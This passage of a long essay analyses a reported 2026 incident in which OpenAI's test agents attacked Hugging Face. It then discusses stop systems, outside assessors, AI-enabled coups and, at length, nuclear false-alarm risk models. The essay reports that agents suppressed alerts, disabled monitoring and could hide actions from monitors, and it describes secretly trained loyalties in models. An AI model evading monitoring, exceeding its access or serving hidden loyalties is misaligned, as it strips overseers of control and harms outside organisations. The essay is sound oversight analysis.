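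OpenAI designed those tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who also bear the commercial cost of a delay. *Path to Astra* attributes the pause and restart to OpenAI as a whole, without naming who decided. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

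In September another research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but earlier press reports gave 20 September. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September, so it responded either within days or after about three weeks.

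OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had just reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

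The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a better example of a timely stop. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The company seems to have acted on a test result before the model harmed anyone outside the company. But cancelling a release does not remove a model from the company's own computers, where the July attack began.

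### A faster way to stop

OpenAI has changed its procedure since July and now expects safety and security staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Under a rule like this, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop.

In November OpenAI announced a central stop system for its research computers, described in *Control Room*. Every research job that runs an agent must have an approved safety case and a job number, and the software that runs the models keeps checking whether that number is still authorised. A researcher or a monitoring program can cancel the authorisation. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model then stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If the stop system itself breaks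 down, all the jobs stop.

That is a sensible choice for a stopping control. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to intervene, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. In July, that decision took weeks.

Unlike a missile, an AI agent may be able to interfere with the systems that track it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI itself said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that did this could make the stop system useless without tampering with it, because nobody would know to use it.

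### Why one company's pause may not help much

Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. In February 2026 it weakened that promise, so it no longer has to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones went ahead.

Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in a year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one incident is 27.1%. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls to about 23%. But if its rivals hurry in response and each one's risk rises to 12.4%, the total returns to 27.1%. If all three halved their risk, the total would fall to about 14%.

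Anthropic's argument could be right, but that depends on how much rivals speed up, which nobody has measured. Every other company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The argument also applies better to some dangers than to others. OpenAI's own tests caused the attack on Hugging Face, and stopping those tests would have prevented it regardless of what Anthropic or Google did. But one company can usually only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

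Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If that gap also holds for dangerous abilities, a company that refuses to release a model may have only about four months before people who never agreed to any safeguards can download a comparable one. By comparison, OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks.

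The estimate is an average, and open models may lag further behind in a particular skill such as hacking. It also covers only published models, not unreleased ones such as the research model behind the July attack, so the companies' lead may be longer. Even four months is useful if software makers spend it repairing the flaws that the new model can find. A handful of companies can withdraw access to the ability until an open model has it too, but after that nobody knows how many people have it, as happened with poxviruses once a laboratory could make one from mail-order DNA.

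OpenAI now says it wants shared limits. In a 30 November essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each successive level of ability. Those levels might depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

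A shared rule would remove Anthropic's objection, because no careful company would fall behind by obeying it. It would work only if companies could check one another's figures and if developers of open models, including those in China, joined.

### Blocking and reporting

Most of the outsiders that governments and companies have proposed as a check can only report what they find.

| Outside or second holder | Can it block an action? | What it can do |
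|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | No | Publish findings, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Not by law | Assess the company's safety controls |
| State disclosure laws | Mostly no | Require reports and impose fines |
| Safety committee of OpenAI's foundation board | Yes, for releases | Require safety measures or halt a release |
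| A court | Yes | Order a company to change its practices |
| Cloud provider | Yes | Cut off the computers it supplies |

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of finished models, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

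Apollo's six assessors have four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and they can explain how the removals affect their conclusions. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

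Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

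Von Arx's objection is serious, given what happened in May and June. An assessor who could read staff discussions might have noticed the warning signs that the people in charge missed, while one who sees only what OpenAI selects is likely to overlook the same problems OpenAI does.

The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a promise and might get bad publicity.

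State laws can require more than companies voluntarily promise. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. An auditor under such laws can discover that a company is breaking its own rules, but someone else has to make the company stop.

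A court has the power to block a frontier AI system. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Because the case began four months after the attack, it is a way to prevent the next incident, not to interrupt one in progress.

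The argument for a stopping control that any one holder can use also supports letting outside evaluators stop a training run, at least for short pauses. But a company would probably be more careful about what it showed to people who could halt its work, and an evaluator could make serious mistakes or come under pressure from a rival. As a compromise, an evaluator could impose a pause of a few days, and a regulator or court would have to approve any extension. This would require a law, since a company is unlikely to keep giving such power to outsiders whose decisions it dislikes.

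Reporting is still valuable. The public learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, and California drew much of the material for its lawsuit from published reports about OpenAI. But the terms of investigators' access matter a great deal. The reader who praised the agent that refused also criticised OpenAI's restrictions on METR and Redwood, and suggested a law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, as American airlines must admit the National Transportation Safety Board.

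### When a few people no longer need the rest

The danger discussed so far comes from AI systems that nobody stops. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry instead about systems that obey too few people.

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, and the coup collapsed after commanders of elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation, and withholding it would no longer stop a coup.

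Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a company could secretly train this kind of loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopted. This would be especially dangerous because later models might inherit the loyalty. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy, and use them before anyone else caught up.

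Much of this is still speculative. Current AI cannot replace an army, and a coup takes physical force and some public acceptance. Even if a company could plan a coup with AI, the government might stop it by sending police to its data centres. The argument is stronger when applied to a head of state, who already commands the police and the army and would need AI only to replace the people who might disobey.

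Competition is another obstacle, because no group keeps exclusive access for long if open models are only four months behind. That protection could fail if AI speeds up AI research enough to turn a four-month lead into a much larger gap in ability. Who owns the computers also matters, because a group that can run a million copies of a model has an advantage over one that can run a hundred.

The events of July are also evidence against an imminent coup, since someone planning one needs systems that follow instructions, and OpenAI's agents did not. But this protection will shrink as developers make models more obedient, because the same control that makes an accident less likely also gives more power to whoever issues the orders.

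Concern about concentrated power is now common within the AI industry. Altman wrote in September that AI could go very badly if people lost control to it or if power ended up with a single person or company. In an earlier essay, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he and OpenAI's chief scientist argued that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". Distributing power is a good way to guard against a coup, but if that means giving everyone the most capable models, it also lets more people start a cyberattack or design a pathogen.

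Most of the remedies that Davidson and his co-authors propose add people who can detect or obstruct a misuse of AI, without giving those people dangerous systems of their own. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, independent auditors to search models for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that one corrupted model could not control an entire force. Their proposal to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups is harder to judge, because every group that receives full access can also misuse it.

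A central stop system has similar risks. Whoever approves jobs in Control Room can stop a colleague's work and let their own continue, so approving a job needs agreement from more people than ending one does. Control Room's job records could help expose an executive who was secretly training a model loyal to themselves, if someone outside management can read them.

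## Estimating how much a human refusal lowers the probability

One of the agents in OpenAI's tests refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack went ahead anyway. A refusal prevents a catastrophe only if someone in the same position would otherwise have let it happen and nobody else would have stopped it. Estimating a refusal's effect therefore means estimating the chances of events that never took place.

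### Multiplying three chances

The rough calculation for Arkhipov in 1962 used a general method that needs three probabilities. The first is the chance that the error would have got past this post without the refusal. This should be judged by considering who else might have been on duty, since they might also have refused. The second is the chance that every later step would then have let the error through. This estimate has to assume that the error has already passed this post, because a duty officer who confirms a false alarm makes it more convincing to everyone above him. The third is the chance that the result would have been a catastrophe rather than something smaller, such as a single explosion at sea.

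The table applies the method to an imaginary officer who rejects a false warning of attack. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Another officer would have confirmed the alarm | 10% | 80% |
| Every later step would have let it through | 1% | 50% |
| The launch would have led to catastrophe | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the refusal prevented a catastrophe | 0.02% | 36% |

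The high estimate is 1,800 times the low one. If the catastrophe would have killed 200 million people, the figure Kennedy gave, the refusal saved an expected 40,000 lives with the low inputs and 72 million with the high ones. The officer deserves a medal under either estimate, but the two would justify very different levels of spending on people like him.

Most of the spread comes from the chance that later steps fail, which varies fifty-fold. That chance depends heavily on how independently the later people judge, as with the three holders of a launch control.

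The calculation changes slightly for a designer deciding whether to keep a person in the post or install a machine that relays every alarm. The top row becomes the chance that a person would refuse, and the designer multiplies the result by the number of errors that reach the post each year. With one error a decade, the same percentages give a benefit of between 0.002% and 3.6% a year.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes how the cryptographer Martin Hellman used a chain like this to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, one of which did. He guessed a 10–50% chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives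 a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. A refusal like Arkhipov's would lower the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon.

Baum and his co-authors object that Hellman should also have used ranges for the historical figures, since a slightly different history might have produced one starting event or five. This matters less than it seems, because the record contains one crisis in 50 years however many starting events one counts, so the product of those two figures stays at 2% a year. The main weakness is that the estimate depends on a single crisis.

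### Thousands of harmless alarms

False alarms are much more common than crises, so they might seem to offer better data. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report counted the conferences American warning posts held at each level of concern.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences about a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
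| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

In all 3,703 routine cases, satellites had picked up something hot or staff had repositioned a sensor. Sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch will also detect many other things, which partly explains the high count. One of the four threat assessment conferences followed a real Soviet launch, which was part of a training exercise in March 1980.

The table can be read as evidence that staff reliably filter out false alarms. They looked into 147 possible threats in 18 months, raised the level of alert four times and never had to bring in the president. Defence secretary Harold Brown took this view and, according to Time, told President Carter that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data.

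On the other reading, the table shows frequent exposure to danger, because each alarm was another chance for the filter to fail. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser whom Wright quotes, said after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Repairs were also imperfect. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, engineers changed a computer program to recognise a repeat of the error, but according to the Defense Department memo, it did not immediately recognise the repeat on 6 June.

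The number of alarms can't settle the argument. Between 1977 and 1983, American posts held 999 display conferences about possible threats, and none led to a launch. At the usual 95% level, that record is compatible with a chance of up to 0.3% that any one alarm would cause a launch. With about 143 alarms a year, the yearly risk could be as high as 35%. Seven years without a launch give the same upper limit if one ignores the alarms. A larger number of harmless alarms lowers the limit on the risk from each one, but it also means proportionally more occasions each year when a launch could happen, so the two effects cancel.

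The way each alarm ended is more informative. An alarm that a separate sensor disproves within a minute is evidence that the filter works, but one that ends only because a single officer has a hunch is evidence of danger. The record at the lower levels is also weak evidence of how the higher levels would perform, because only alarms that have already convinced somebody get that far. For example, dismissing hundreds of stray heat signals a year does not show that staff could dismiss the display of November 1979.

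### A fault tree for a mistaken launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses the record of past alarms to estimate the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Such a war begins when one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

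The model is a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers use to work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of routes that are each enough on their own. A false alarm has to rise through the levels of conference to the leader, who then has to decide to launch. The tree has separate branches for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country.

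In a crisis, it takes less sensor evidence to conclude that an attack is under way. Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and his co-authors, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three justified high confidence in an attack. Normally, both types of sensor would have had to agree. In a crisis, when a mistake was most likely, the intelligence would already point to war, so one false sensor reading could be enough. NORAD could also treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

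An alarm that staff have not explained by the deadline can reach the leader as a real threat. If explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average and the leader has w minutes, then in the model the chance that it is still unexplained is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes, the chance is 75% after one minute and 4% after 11.

The main inputs come partly from the article and partly from its supplement, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

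| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2%, lasting 13–30 days | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms about a possible threat | 43–255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain an alarm | 1–6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Time to decide | Almost none to about 25 minutes | Missile flight times |
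| Leader launches on a false alarm in a calm period | 33% on average | One case, in 1995 |
| Leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | 50% on average | None |

The computer drew 10,000 sets of inputs from these ranges. The chance of war averaged 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe an alarm in a calm period, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. So crises account for about half the average risk, though the inputs imply they take up only a little over half a day a year on average.

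The estimated chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm is close to guesswork. Where they had no cases, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. For calm periods they had one case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995, which lowers the average to 33% under their formula. A second such decision would lower it to 25%. This method is reasonable with so little data, but it assumes that before 1995 a leader was as likely as not to start a nuclear war on a false alarm. Many people would have started with a much lower estimate. If leaders would launch on only 1% of the alarms that reached them, in calm or crisis, the average yearly risk would fall from 2% to roughly 0.05%.

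Barrett and colleagues found that cutting the rate of false alarms reduced the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because with fewer past alarms there is less evidence that staff can stop the next one. In a simplified version of their formula, 36 serious alarms in 36 years without a failure imply a risk of 2.6% a year, and 18 alarms over the same period imply 2.5%. This effect comes from uncertainty about how reliably staff stop false alarms, so fixing a faulty chip that causes them still reduces the actual risk.

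The other inputs also have problems. The alarm rates were thirty years old when the article appeared, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s, and the model assumes that Soviet and Russian warning systems behave like American ones. The model is probably more useful for comparing remedies, since the same guesses affect each of them. In the model, two remedies lower the median risk from 0.9% without requiring anyone to refuse an order. The risk falls to 0.3% if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believes the other has done so, and to 0.5% if both take their forces off alert half the time without the other being able to tell when.

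### Later estimates

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* returned to the risk of mistaken war between the United States and Russia. The broader 2018 model covers 14 routes to nuclear war between any countries and lists 60 historical incidents. Its makers declined to calculate a probability because they thought an estimate would require too much guesswork and probably be quite wrong.

They also declined to say how close each incident came to war, because specialists disagree. They cite a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and others, who argued that many incidents came quite close, and a 2017 study by Tertrais, who argued that none since 1945 had. Even for B-59, the 2018 paper gives two incompatible accounts of whether Savitsky was really prepared to fire.

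The model divides nuclear wars into those that begin with a deliberate first strike and those that begin with a false belief that an attack is under way. The yearly risk is the rate of provocations times the chance that one leads to a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs times the chance that one leads to a launch. An officer who rejects false alarms reduces only the second part, and may not stop a leader who orders a first strike knowing that no attack is coming.

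The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* reports that in May 2024 prediction markets gave a 20% chance of a nuclear detonation other than a test by 2035. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a year. This is similar to the 2013 average mostly by coincidence, because the market question covered accidental and unauthorised explosions as well as attacks by any country.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

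A simpler approach is to count the years without a nuclear war, without modelling its possible causes. If the yearly risk p is constant, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is (1 − p)⁸⁰. As with unauthorised detonations, this falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so the record gives reason to reject any higher constant risk at the 95% level. Barrett and colleagues applied the same test to their own model, and the 37 years to 2012 gave a ceiling of 8%, well above their average of 2%.

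| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 7% | 0.3% |

The record is good evidence against the top of the 2013 interval but hardly distinguishes between the lower figures. Eighty years without a war are only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% (one war in a thousand years on average) as at 1% (one in a hundred).

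The risk has certainly not been constant either. If it was 30% in 1962, it could still have averaged 3.3% a year over the other 79 years without making the record surprising. It may also fall or rise in the future. The Latecomer suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may strengthen the longer nobody uses them, while new weapons or worse relations between governments could raise the risk.

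Counting the war of 1945 gives a rate of one nuclear war in about 80 years, which is also a poor guide. Only one country had the bomb then, so it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation.

### The refusals that people remember

People remember Arkhipov and Petrov because each is supposed to have refused. Cases in which an officer passed on a false alarm and somebody else stopped it are little known, but they are better evidence about whether the later steps work. On 3 June 1980 a Pentagon duty officer raised a false alarm to the next level, and in 1995 the Russian chain of command passed one to the president, but nobody launched in either case.

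Suppose 20 serious false alarms reach duty officers. The officers reject ten and pass on the other ten, and later checks stop all of those. A historian who collected only the refusals would find that peace followed every one, but would miss that it also followed every alarm the officers passed on. The refusals in this example therefore made no difference to the outcome.

*Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) describes two incidents from 1962 in which catastrophe was avoided without anyone refusing to act. In August, a B-52 carrying at least three thermonuclear bombs took a wrong course over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles. It was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a ground radar station noticed the mistake and radioed a correction. On 26 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a base in California launched a long-range missile on a planned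 test without Washington's knowledge, while crews nearby were preparing other missiles to carry nuclear warheads. Nobody stopped the launch, but it did not lead to a catastrophe.

Toton and Scouras call both incidents close calls, but note that nobody has assessed how likely either was to lead to nuclear escalation. The Soviet Union may not have noticed the missile. If it did notice and stayed calm, that is evidence that the Soviet side could keep a mistaken launch from escalating, but otherwise the launch just happened to go unseen.

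Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction by hiding incidents that would make the world look more dangerous. According to the National Security Archive, the public did not know about the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 until Brown's memo was released. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers, though its spokesmen thought such messages might occur two or three times a year. It is hard to say whether the missing cases were mostly heroic refusals, routine corrections or mistakes that had no consequences.

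The record also cannot show whether an officer has excellent judgement or would reject any alarm, because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. Either kind of officer can prevent a mistaken war, but a government that relies on deterrence needs to know which kind it has.

### The anthropic shadow

People can only look back on a history in which no nuclear war killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. They wrote about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but Baum and colleagues apply the argument to nuclear war and take it as a reason to think the risk is higher than the historical record suggests.

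Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period then has a 50% chance of being quiet, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45% chance of an eruption that leaves nobody alive. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about 5 of every 55 periods, or one in 11, while the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

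Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but says it answers the wrong question. The arithmetic gives the frequency that survivors should expect to see if the true rate is 50%. Survivors need to estimate the true rate from the frequency they saw, one in 11, and from the fact that they survived.

Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and the true rate is either one in two or one in 11 per period. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Given survival, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect the shadow argument describes. Together, these two facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to one. Thomas concludes that, with a long enough record, the observed frequency is a reliable guide.

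He supports this by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have discovered an eruption that killed all humans, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her, and she would estimate the eruption rate from the observed frequency as usual. A human with the same geological data has the same relevant information, except that he knows he is the human and she knows she is the Martian. It is hard to see why that difference should change his estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

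The best analogy for the opposing view is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches only big fish and so reveals little about small ones. Thomas replies that how much the catch reveals about small fish depends on why the net has big holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small ones. Similarly, the survival of people to study the record is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

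One step in his argument is disputed. The number of people who ever live depends on whether a fatal eruption occurs, and some philosophers think a person's own existence is evidence about that number. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on philosophers settling this question. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also rejects the shadow, although it calls its position extremely uncertain.

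Thomas seems to be right, and if so, the ceiling of 3.7% a year needs no correction for the shadow. Even if he is wrong, the correction for nuclear war might be small. The formula from the volcano example raises an observed frequency by about a tenth if 90% of nuclear wars would leave people able to study the past, and doubles it if half would.
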